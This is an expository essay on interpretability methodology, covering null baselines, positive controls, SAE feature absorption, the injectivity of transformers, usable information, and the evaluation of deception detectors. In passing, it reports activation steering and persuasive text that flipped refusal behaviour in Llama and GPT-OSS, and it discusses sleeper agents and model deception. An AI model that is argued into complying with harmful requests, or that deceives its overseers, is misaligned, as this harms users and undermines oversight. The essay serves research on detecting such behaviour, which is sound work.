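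The failure in the first row shows why a test needs both a null baseline and a positive control. The test measured how much of a direction lay within a three-dimensional subspace for moral content. For the null baseline, Reblitz-Richardson drew random directions with the same pattern of variance as the activations, and 95 per cent of them scored below 0.557. For the positive control, known moral directions scored only 0.40 to 0.47. A low score was therefore no evidence that a direction lacked moral content. The activations at that position varied along only about 15 effective dimensions, so even a random direction would typically have a large part of its length in any three of them.

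Null baselines can also overturn a positive result. Adding a harmfulness direction to Llama's activations first seemed to flip 23 per cent of its replies between complying and refusing. In a later test, the same direction flipped none, while random directions of the same length flipped as many as 61 per cent at one strength and 83 per cent at another. The flipped replies were therefore not evidence that the harmfulness direction had a special effect.

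The GPT-OSS result came from a very small sample. Text arguing that a request was harmful made the model refuse all seven harmless requests, but text arguing that a request was harmless did not make it comply with any of seven harmful ones. Zero out of seven is compatible with a true compliance rate of about 40 per cent. When Reblitz-Richardson tried arguments of increasing strength, the strongest made the model comply with six out of ten.

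Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the study includes only failures that someone caught, so it can't estimate how many the checks missed. One error had already reached publication in an earlier paper from the programme, which reported that late layers were 7 to 15 times as fragile as early ones. Correcting for the size of the activations reduced this to about 2. A fresh reading of the results caught the mistake, not the checklist. We don't know how often a faulty instrument passes these checks, so passing them is weaker evidence than it would be if we did. They are still worth running because most take little effort and each can expose a definite fault.

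### Certificates for recovered features

Even when an instrument works properly, its result may depend on an arbitrary threshold. Tajfar and Tajfar (2026), in *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, studied this in toy models and synthetic data, where the true features are known. They count a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some direction in the dictionary is high enough. With a standard threshold, 55 per cent of features changed status across three training runs, while the features' average best cosine similarity moved by at most 0.0054, so a stable average can hide changes in many individual features.

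A certificate is a proven condition under which a feature must remain recovered when the dictionary changes. For example, suppose a feature counts as recovered when some dictionary direction has a cosine of at least 0.7 with it, which means an angle of at most about 46 degrees. If the best direction has a cosine of 0.9 with the true feature, it lies about 26 degrees away. A direction in the new dictionary within 19 degrees of the old one is then within about 45 degrees of the feature, so the feature still counts as recovered.

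Tajfar and Tajfar also prove results about feature dimensionality, Elhage and colleagues' measure of how much of a dimension a feature has to itself. The original measure can jump by 1 when a feature's vector shrinks to zero. Tajfar and Tajfar give a smoothed version that can change only by a limited amount when the weights change slightly.

It is not yet known whether certificates can be made useful for trained networks. In the experiments the certificates were never wrong, but they couldn't guarantee anything informative about dictionaries from separate training runs, or even from two stages of the same run, because the dictionaries differed too much. Tajfar and Tajfar did not test real language models or determine the exact value of a constant in one of the bounds. AI systems drafted and reviewed the proofs, and no human mathematician apart from the two authors has verified them. The reviewer's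 comments on eight statements are still unresolved. The simple argument about angles is easy to check by hand, but the more intricate bounds deserve some caution until other mathematicians have checked them.

### Absorption

An SAE can also miss a feature that the activations clearly contain. Suppose a network has a direction **s** for words that start with S and a direction **t** for the word "short". The two are at right angles and have length 1. The activation for "short" is **s** + **t**, while the activation for any other word that starts with S is **s** plus a vector at right angles to both.

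An SAE with one latent for each direction reconstructs "short" with both latents at strength 1. If the penalty is λ times the sum of the strengths, the total penalty is 2λ. But training can turn the second latent to (**s** + **t**)/√2, which also has length 1. At strength √2, this latent reconstructs "short" by itself, with a penalty of about 1.41λ.

The SAE makes this saving only if the latent for "starts with S" is inactive on "short" but active on other words that start with S. The encoder can easily do this by projecting the activation onto **s** − **t**, which gives 0 for "short" and 1 for the others. Researchers call this absorption, because the latent for "short" takes over part of the more general latent's role. Paulo and Belrose mention a similar case, in which a latent for words that start with L may be inactive on "lion".

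The dictionary's limited size, given earlier as a reason to expect few latents for combinations of features, doesn't prevent absorption, because the dictionary has two latents with or without it. SAEs that keep only the k strongest latents have no sparsity penalty, but they face a similar pressure, since using one latent instead of two leaves room for another among the k.

Absorption is easy to overlook because every text that activates the general latent does contain a word starting with S, so the latent's label looks perfect. The problem appears only if someone checks words that don't activate the latent. If an ordinary probe can detect from the activation for "short" that the word starts with S, the activation contains that information and the SAE has failed to capture it in the expected latent. A latent for French could miss "bonjour" in the same way if another latent activated on that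 word instead.

More training data does not reliably prevent absorption. Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens often showed less absorption than those trained on 500 million. Paulo and Belrose found no evidence of absorption in their own SAEs, but they note that researchers had mostly used the standard measure on the residual stream, whereas these SAEs read MLP outputs.

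### Positive controls

When an instrument finds nothing, researchers need to know whether there was anything to find. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) shows how to check this in a study of whether language models can report changes to their own computation. Ferrara altered the activations at layer 16 in some runs, left them unchanged in others, called sham runs, and asked each model whether its computation had been altered. None of the eight models answered better than chance. In the largest experiment, with 11,216 pairs of altered and sham runs from two models, the AUROC was about 0.5007.

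This could be because the alteration left no trace in the activations, because the test could not register a correct report, or because the models failed to report a trace that was there.

To test for a trace, Ferrara trained a probe to distinguish altered runs from sham runs. On 48 new activations its accuracy was 0.958 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.750 for Mistral-7B. None of 200 probes trained on shuffled labels did as well for either model. Probes at later layers made no errors, so the trace was still there shortly before the models produced their answers.

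To check the test itself, Ferrara trained a copy of Qwen to report this kind of alteration and put it through the same procedure, using directions that had not appeared in its training. The copy answered correctly in all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs. The remaining explanation is that the ordinary models did not turn the trace of the alteration into a correct answer.

These controls have limits. The probes covered only two of the eight models, and the specially trained copy produced a very clear signal, so it doesn't show that the test would detect a faint one. A yes-or-no answer is also a crude measure. Qwen answered that nothing had changed in every run that Ferrara could score, but its confidence in that answer was lower after an alteration and separated altered runs from sham runs with an AUROC of 0.647.

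A positive control can also help explain a result that looks like a broken experiment. When Reblitz-Richardson patched Llama's activations, the effect on refusal was erratic, but the same patch consistently changed the model's moral judgements, so the patch was working. Llama refused 83 to 100 per cent of the harmful requests before the patch, which left little room for refusal to increase.

Someone who finds no latent for French could run a similar check on the SAE. They could add a known direction to the activations for some of the texts, train a new SAE and see whether it learns a latent for that direction. The added direction should be about as strong and as common as the feature they are looking for, since an SAE that learns a strong, common direction may still miss a weaker or rarer one.

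### What a null result or an alarm is worth

Let *h* be the share of real features that an instrument detects, and *a* its false-alarm rate, the share of absent features that it reports as present. A null result multiplies the odds that a feature exists by (1 − *h*)/(1 − *a*), and a detection multiplies them by *h*/*a*. The table is calculated with even prior odds and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

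| Real features that the instrument finds | Chance that the feature exists after a null result | Chance that it exists after a detection |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 92% |
| 80% | 17% | 94% |
| 95% | 5% | 95% |

If an instrument finds 60 per cent of real features, a null result multiplies the odds that the feature is present by 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42. Starting from even odds, that leaves a 30 per cent chance that the feature is present. If the instrument finds 95 per cent, the multiplier is 0.05/0.95 and the chance falls to 5 per cent. A detection is nearly equally strong evidence in both cases, so a method whose detections are usually correct can still be a poor guide to which features a network lacks.

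The meaning of a null result also depends on how probable the feature was before the test. A model that writes fluent French very probably has some feature for the language. If we put that probability at 90 per cent beforehand, a null result from the weakest instrument in the table lowers it only to 79 per cent.

Researchers can estimate *h* with positive controls, but they need many of them. If an SAE finds 12 of 20 planted features, the best estimate is 60 per cent, but the true figure could reasonably be from 36 to 81 per cent. After a null result, the chance that the feature is present would then be between 17 and 40 per cent. A second instrument helps only if it fails for different reasons. Two independent null results from instruments that each find 60 per cent of features would reduce the chance to 15 per cent, but two SAEs that are both prone to absorption may miss the same feature.

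The same reasoning applies to alarms about individual texts. The earlier projection for French raised an alarm on 84 per cent of French texts and 16 per cent of other texts, so if 1 text in 100 is French, only about 5 per cent of its alarms are correct. A text that raises no alarm has only a 0.2 per cent chance of being French.

The instrument is still of some use, because a flag raises the chance that a text is French from 1 per cent to 5 per cent. If a second instrument with the same error rates also flagged the text, the chance would rise to 22 per cent, and if a third did too, it would rise to 59 per cent, provided that the instruments' errors were independent.

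## Detectable in principle and detectable in practice

After any null result, a better instrument might still find the feature. The meaning of "detectable" therefore depends on how good an instrument we are allowed to imagine. The table lists, from weakest to strongest, four claims that people might make when they call French detectable in a network's activations.

| Claim | What it means for French |
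|---|---|
| The activations contain the information | An observer with unlimited computing power could tell French texts from others |
| A feasible computation could extract it | Some program could do this in a reasonable time, whether or not anyone can find that program |
| A stated class of instrument can extract it from obtainable data | For example, a linear probe can do it after training on a few thousand labelled texts |
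| Researchers could find it without knowing what to look for | An unsupervised method, such as an SAE, would reveal French to people who had not planned to test for it |

Each claim implies those above it in the table, but not those below. For example, an encrypted French text still determines its language, and anyone with the key can quickly identify it. But if the cipher is good, a researcher without the key could train a probe on thousands of encrypted texts, correctly labelled by language, and still do no better than chance. A feasible computation for identifying the language exists, but the researcher can't learn it from the data.

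Developers can record every weight and activation in their models exactly, so access is seldom the obstacle, although outsiders can't inspect the internals of many commercial models. If a model has 40 layers and 4,000 numbers in each activation, a text of 1,000 tokens produces 160 million numbers in the residual stream alone. Weber needed a more sensitive device to detect gravitational waves, but interpretability researchers already have these numbers and need to work out what to compute from them.

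### No more information than the text

Information theory gives an exact meaning to the claim that activations contain information about a property. Let T be the property, such as whether a text is in French, and let R be the activations. The entropy H(T) measures how uncertain T is before anyone looks, and is 1 bit if half the texts are French. H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal observer who knows R. The mutual information is the difference:

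I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued that the natural quantity for a probe to estimate is I(T; R), the mutual information between a linguistic property T and the network's representation R. But they also showed that R can't reveal anything about T that the text S doesn't, because R is computed from S. This result, I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S), is a case of the data-processing inequality, which states that computing on data never adds information to it.

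If no two texts produce the same activations, the two quantities are equal. An observer with unlimited computing power could run the network on one text after another until the activations matched, and so recover the original text and all its properties. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that, under this assumption, the language model BERT holds exactly as much information about the grammar of a sentence as the sentence itself. Looking for grammar in its activations would then be "nonsensical", because the answer is known in advance.

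If a network gives every text different activations, those activations contain information about every property of the text, including its language, whether its number of letters is prime, and whether its third word appears in *Hamlet*. This doesn't depend on what the network learned, since a network with random weights can also give every text different activations. We therefore learn almost nothing about a network from the claim that its activations contain information about French.

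Saying that a property of the network's behaviour is detectable in principle is also nearly uninformative. The prompt and the weights determine how likely a sleeper agent is to write insecure code, so someone who knew the weights could in principle work this out from the prompt without recording any activations. A probe is useful because it is much quicker than that calculation.

The claim does have some content when the activations come from only part of the network. Most language models process text from left to right, so the activation at one position depends only on the tokens up to that point. If a text switches from English to French in its second paragraph, activations from the first paragraph can reveal the switch only as far as that paragraph makes it predictable. A layer may also lose some of the information in its input, as in the earlier example of three features whose directions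 cancelled.

### Whether language models keep the whole text

A function is injective if it never gives the same output for two different inputs. Pimentel and colleagues assumed that language models were injective. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved this for transformers that read from left to right, under conditions that cover most ordinary training. They also proved it for the activation at the last token alone, which is a stronger result than proving it for the activations at all positions together.

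The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their last-token activations as a function of the network's weights. If the network's components are smooth enough (real-analytic), this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts. Training usually starts from random weights, which have zero probability of falling in the set. Because there are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, the same is true for all pairs of prompts at once. Nikolaou and colleagues also show that a step of gradient descent can stretch and bend a region of possible weights but can't flatten it onto a set with no volume, so the network remains injective with probability one after any finite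 number of training steps.

Exceptions are possible, but someone would have to build them deliberately. For example, if two tokens had exactly the same embedding, swapping them would not change the activations.

Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions, meaning pairs of prompts with the same activation. They compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions in any of the models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last, both far above the 0.000001 threshold they used for a collision. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations and added every possible next token to each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and they again found no collisions.

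The theorem is about real numbers, whereas computers store numbers with limited precision. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no collisions in Llama 3 and Qwen models at full precision, or after rounding the activations to 8 bits per number. Rounding to 4 bits produced a modest number of collisions, mostly in the deeper layers. With long enough prompts, collisions must exist at any fixed precision. An activation of 4,000 numbers with 16 bits each has 2⁶⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible values. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so there are more prompts of 3,800 tokens than possible activations. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, however, so this doesn't mean two ordinary texts are likely to collide.

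### From a unique answer to a computed one

Injectivity guarantees that the activations determine the text, but not that anyone can work the text out. Nikolaou and colleagues give a fast method, SipIt, that works if an observer has one layer's activations at every position. The activation at the first position depends only on the first token, so the observer tries tokens until one reproduces that activation. Once the first token is known, the observer can find the second in the same way, and so on. For a prompt of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, this takes at most a million attempts, whereas guessing the whole prompt at once could take about 10⁹⁴. SipIt uses gradients to try the most likely tokens first. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without error, in an average of 28 seconds each. Trying tokens in random order was just as accurate but took more than an hour.

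This method doesn't work for an observer who has only the last activation, because the observer can't check the tokens one at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues write that exact recovery is still possible in principle but leave an efficient algorithm to future work. The last activation contains information as complete as the activations at every position, but a feasible recovery method is known only for the latter. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), which studies the version with every position, similarly describes the problem as having a single correct answer that is difficult to compute efficiently.

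The result may extend to the model's output. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches a proof that a model's next-token probabilities almost surely identify the whole prompt. If so, one could in principle tell from the probabilities for the last word of a long English report whether its first sentence was in French, but this would not show that the model was still representing French at that point.

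Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that missing information is not the reason a probe fails. Within the limits of precision, this is right for properties of the text, and it gives another reason not to treat a failed probe as evidence of absence. But the theorem also weakens what a successful probe can show. If the information is certain to be there, a probe's success can be evidence only of the form in which the network keeps it. According to *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026), it is still an open question how this recoverable information is arranged and how that arrangement relates to the directions the model uses for its predictions.

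The proof doesn't cover image networks, many of which use ReLU and so can give different inputs the same output. Spiridonov and colleagues measured how much of its input each layer preserves in nine image networks. For each layer, they trained a linear decoder to rebuild small patches of the input from the layer's output at the same location. Their score, R², is the share of the variance in new patches that the decoder reproduces. In seven of the nine networks, layers whose filters cover more than one location scored close to 1 at the start of the network but only 0.1 to 0.4 at the end.

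The best predictor of a layer's score was how much the layer compressed its input. Spiridonov and colleagues measured compression by dividing the number of dimensions needed to capture 98 per cent of the variance in the patches by the number of values in the layer's output. When this ratio was below 1, the decoder recovered almost everything, however deep the layer was. But even a score of 0.1 does not prove that the layer lost the rest. Larger decoders often recovered more, and each decoder received the output from only one location, although neighbouring outputs cover parts of the same patch. Spiridonov and colleagues therefore treat the score as a lower bound on how much information the layer kept, and this bound depends on the decoder.

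### Usable information

If an ideal observer can always find the property, a more informative question is what a limited observer can find. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, answer it by replacing the ideal observer with a stated class of predictors, V. Each predictor f in the class takes an activation x and gives a probability to each possible answer y. Its loss on one example is −log₂ of the probability that it gave to the right answer. A probability of ½ costs 1 bit, and a probability close to 1 costs almost nothing. The uncertainty that remains for the class is the lowest average loss that any of its members can reach:

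H_V(Y | X) = inf E[−log₂ f[x](y)], taken over all f in V.

The usable information is the reduction in loss that comes from seeing the activation:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X),

where ∅ means that the predictor sees nothing. Xu and colleagues require that the class always have the option of ignoring the activation, so usable information can't be negative. If V contains every possible function, the formula gives the ordinary mutual information. For the earlier projection on which French texts average 2 and others 0, the best logistic probe has about 0.49 bits of usable information, out of the 1 bit needed to identify the language every time.

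The exclusive-or of two bits shows how much the class can matter. Suppose each input consists of two sentences, each equally likely to be in French or English regardless of the other's language. The activation has two numbers, *a* and *b*. The first is 1 if the first sentence is in French and 0 otherwise, and the second is defined the same way for the second sentence. The property is that the two sentences are in different languages, which is true when exactly one of the numbers is 1. Together, *a* and *b* determine whether the property holds, so the activation contains 1 bit of information about it.

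Logistic regression on *a* and *b* can't use any of that bit. It computes a score, w₁*a* + w₂*b* + c, and turns a high score into a high probability that the languages differ. The score is c when both sentences are English and w₁ + w₂ + c when both are French, for a total of w₁ + w₂ + 2c. The scores for the two mixed cases, w₁ + c and w₂ + c, add up to the same total, so the probe can't give low scores to both matching pairs and high scores to both mixed ones. The best it can do is give every input a probability of ½, for a loss of 1 bit, the same as without the activation.

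A linear rule that predicts "different languages" whenever *a* + *b* exceeds ½ is still right 75 per cent of the time, failing only when both sentences are French. Logistic regression can't match this because its score keeps rising with *a* + *b*. With w₁ = w₂ = 2 and c = −1, for example, it gives the right answer a probability of 0.73 in three cases but only 0.05 in the fourth, so its average loss is 1.44 bits, worse than guessing. If the class also allows a predictor to apply the threshold first and then choose one probability for each side of it, the usable information is 0.31 bits. Two methods that people might both call linear can therefore give different results.

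A small nonlinear probe can detect whether the two sentences are in different languages. If *a* and *b* are each 1 when the corresponding sentence is French and 0 otherwise, one hidden unit can compute ReLU(*a* + *b*) and another ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1), which is 1 only when both sentences are French. Subtracting twice the second unit's output from the first's gives 1 when the languages differ and 0 when they match.

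| Class of instrument | Accuracy of its best member | Usable information |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on *a* and *b* | 50% | 0 bits |
| Linear threshold with a free probability on each side | 75% | 0.31 bits |
| Probe with two hidden ReLU units | 100% | 1 bit |
| Every possible function | 100% | 1 bit |

If a later layer computed the output of the second hidden unit and stored it as a third number, logistic regression on the three numbers would also extract the full bit. Usable information can therefore increase from one layer to the next, although total information can't. Xu and colleagues compare this to decrypting a message, which gives an ideal observer no new information but makes the message much more useful to everyone else. Their definition clarifies what it means for a network to make a property easier to read. In cryptographic theory, a network can also have properties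 that no efficient test can detect.

The definition can also include a baseline. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version, which measures how much a class of predictors can extract about a property from the activations beyond what it can extract from another variable. For French, that variable could be whether the text contains letters such as é or ç. If the usable information nearly disappeared when the predictor was given this variable, the probe would probably be detecting little more than accented letters.

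Researchers can also estimate usable information from examples, whereas mutual information is notoriously hard to estimate when activations have thousands of dimensions. Xu and colleagues prove a limit on the error that is typically inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so four times as many examples halve it. The limit also grows with the ability of the class to fit random labels. A more powerful class might extract more information, but researchers need more data to find out whether it does.

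### Choosing the class in advance

A researcher can choose a class of probe before the experiment, or try every kind and keep whichever works best. Pimentel and colleagues defended the second approach, because a weak probe can only underestimate the information. In their experiments on English parts of speech, the uncertainty without the activations was 3.61 bits per word. The best probe on BERT left 0.23 bits, so the activations must contain about 3.38 bits. A weaker probe that left 0.5 bits would have shown only 3.11. They saw no reason to penalise a probe for memorising well, as selectivity does, since memorising words is part of learning a language.

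Pimentel and colleagues' own results show that even the strongest available probe falls short of the ideal one. They compared BERT, whose activations depend on the whole sentence, with fastText, which gives each word a fixed list of numbers. In theory, BERT's activations can't contain less information than fastText's about a word's part of speech, because they also determine the word. Yet in six of the eleven languages, the probe for BERT did no better than the probe for fastText. In Basque, the BERT probe left 0.36 bits of uncertainty, compared with 0.29 for the fastText probe. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning the right function from limited data. They therefore measured something closer to usable information, for a class of large probes and a certain amount of training text.

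They also accepted that a perfect probe would reveal something about language but nothing about the network. They recommended that researchers instead study how easily a probe can extract a property, and mentioned the theory of Xu and colleagues as a possible way to define that ease.

The main reason to fix the class of probes is that success is guaranteed if any function is allowed, so it can't distinguish a trained network from an untrained one, whereas success within a restricted class can. Linear probes are a reasonable choice because the next layer could in principle read whatever they read in one step. Fixing the class beforehand also protects against reanalysing the data until a signal appears, which Weber's critics suspected him of doing. If a researcher tries linear probes, then small networks, then large ones, and reports only the first success, the result supports a much weaker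 claim than it appears to.

But the chosen class of probes may be the wrong one. A researcher who had settled on logistic regression would have found nothing in the two-sentence example, even though the network's next layer could compute the answer with two units. The same could happen with a property that a network stores on a circle. A researcher who chooses linear probes in advance is assuming that the network stores the property along a direction, which is often what is in dispute.

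How to choose the class of probes depends on the claim. Someone who says that a network represents French in a simple form should name the class beforehand, since the claim is about that class. Someone who wants an alarm for hidden instructions can use any probe that performs well on new data, and someone who claims that a layer lacks a property should try the strongest probes available. When the purpose is less clear, reporting results for several classes, all chosen in advance, would be more informative. In the two-sentence example, this would give 0 bits for logistic regression and 1 bit for the small network, showing that the information is there but not in a linear form.

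### How many features a layer can hold and return

The choice of decoder class matters even more under superposition, because it determines how many features a decoder can read from a layer of a given size. Suppose a layer has one dimension for two features, and its value is the strength of French minus the strength of dog. Each strength is 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0, independently of the other. A linear decoder can reproduce at most half the variance of either feature, because half the variance of the layer's value comes from the other feature. But a ReLU decoder can read French from positive values and dog from negative ones, and it makes a mistake only when both features are active and cancel out.

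| How often each feature is present | Variance that the ReLU decoder reproduces | Best linear decoder |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of texts | 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 89% | 50% |
| 1% | 99% | 50% |

The nonlinear decoder is therefore much better for rare features and worse for common ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the number of features a layer holds depends on the decoder, how often the features occur together and how much error the researcher will accept.

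They also compare theoretical results on how wide a layer must be. To read back every possible combination of active features, a single linear map needs a width that grows almost with the square of the number active at once, so doubling that number requires nearly four times as many dimensions. Sparse optimisation, the kind of search that sparse coding uses, needs a width that grows only in proportion to the number, apart from a logarithmic factor. If about 300 features were active on each token, as in Anthropic's dictionaries, the square would be 90,000, many times the width of current models. This ignores the constants in the theorem, so it is only a rough guide.

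These are guarantees for the worst case, and a linear probe for French can still work well if the features that interfere with it seldom occur together. But it might fail on unusual combinations that its test set lacks. The advantage of sparse optimisation is harder to use in practice, because the search needs a list of all the feature directions. In compressed sensing, the branch of signal processing that supplied these results, engineers usually design the measurements and so have the equivalent of that list. Interpretability researchers must estimate the directions from the activations, and SAEs trained on the same network disagree, which suggests that these estimates are often unreliable.

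### The missing boroughs

Researchers might not discover a feature even if it were easy to read on its own. Templeton and colleagues found an example in Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but in their largest dictionary, with about 34 million latents, they found latents for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs.

To look for a concept, the researchers gave the model a short phrase that named it, took the five latents that were most active on the last token, and had Claude describe what each one responded to. A person then judged whether any of the descriptions matched the concept. This procedure could miss a latent that ranked below fifth or had a poor description, so some of the missing boroughs may have had latents. But the same pattern appeared for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Concepts common in the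 training text nearly always had a latent, and rare ones usually did not.

Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts. A concept had an even chance of having its own latent when it made up slightly less than one token in N, where N is the number of latents that were ever active. The largest dictionary had about 12 million of these, so its threshold was slightly rarer than one token in 12 million. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion active latents. It would also need far more training data, 100 billion tokens if a concept must appear 100 times for an SAE to learn it, though that number is only a guess.

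A missing latent does not mean the information is missing. As Templeton and colleagues point out, a latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. A researcher could also write sentences about Croydon and Barnet and train an ordinary probe to tell the two sets apart. Both boroughs are probably detectable with a stated instrument and easily obtained data, even if the dictionary has no latent for either.

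The researchers could measure this gap only because they already had a list of boroughs. No such list exists for the model's unfamiliar concepts, so nobody can calculate what share of them the dictionary lacks. Training an SAE on texts about a particular subject would help with rare concepts in that subject, but someone must first suspect that the subject matters. This makes SAEs less likely to reveal concepts nobody thought to look for, since those may well be rare.

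### Properties with few confirmed cases

Some properties are hard to detect in practice because reliably labeled examples are scarce. Training and testing a probe for French is easy because anyone who knows French can label the texts. Deception is much harder to label because a false statement from a model could be a lie, a mistake or part of a story the user asked for. Telling these apart requires knowing what the model represents as true and what its answer is meant to achieve, which is much of what the probe was supposed to find out.

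*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that evaluating a deception detector requires examples that people can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that researchers currently lack them. Researchers can create examples by telling a model to lie or training it to misbehave, as with the sleeper agents. These examples have more reliable labels, but a probe that classifies them correctly may have learned to detect only artificial deception.

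Small samples also limit what a test can establish. If a detector catches all 20 of 20 confirmed cases, its true hit rate could still be as low as 83 per cent. Showing that it raises false alarms in fewer than 1 in 10,000 honest conversations would take about 30,000 confirmed honest conversations with no alarms. A company has plenty of ordinary conversations, but it can't confirm that they are all honest.

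Wrong labels can make a bad detector look better than a good one. Suppose that 1 per cent of the conversations labelled honest contain deception that the labellers missed. A perfect detector would flag them all and appear to have a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. A detector that missed them all but was otherwise perfect would appear to have no false alarms. Reviewing the alarms by hand would correct this only if the reviewers could recognise deception that the labellers had missed.
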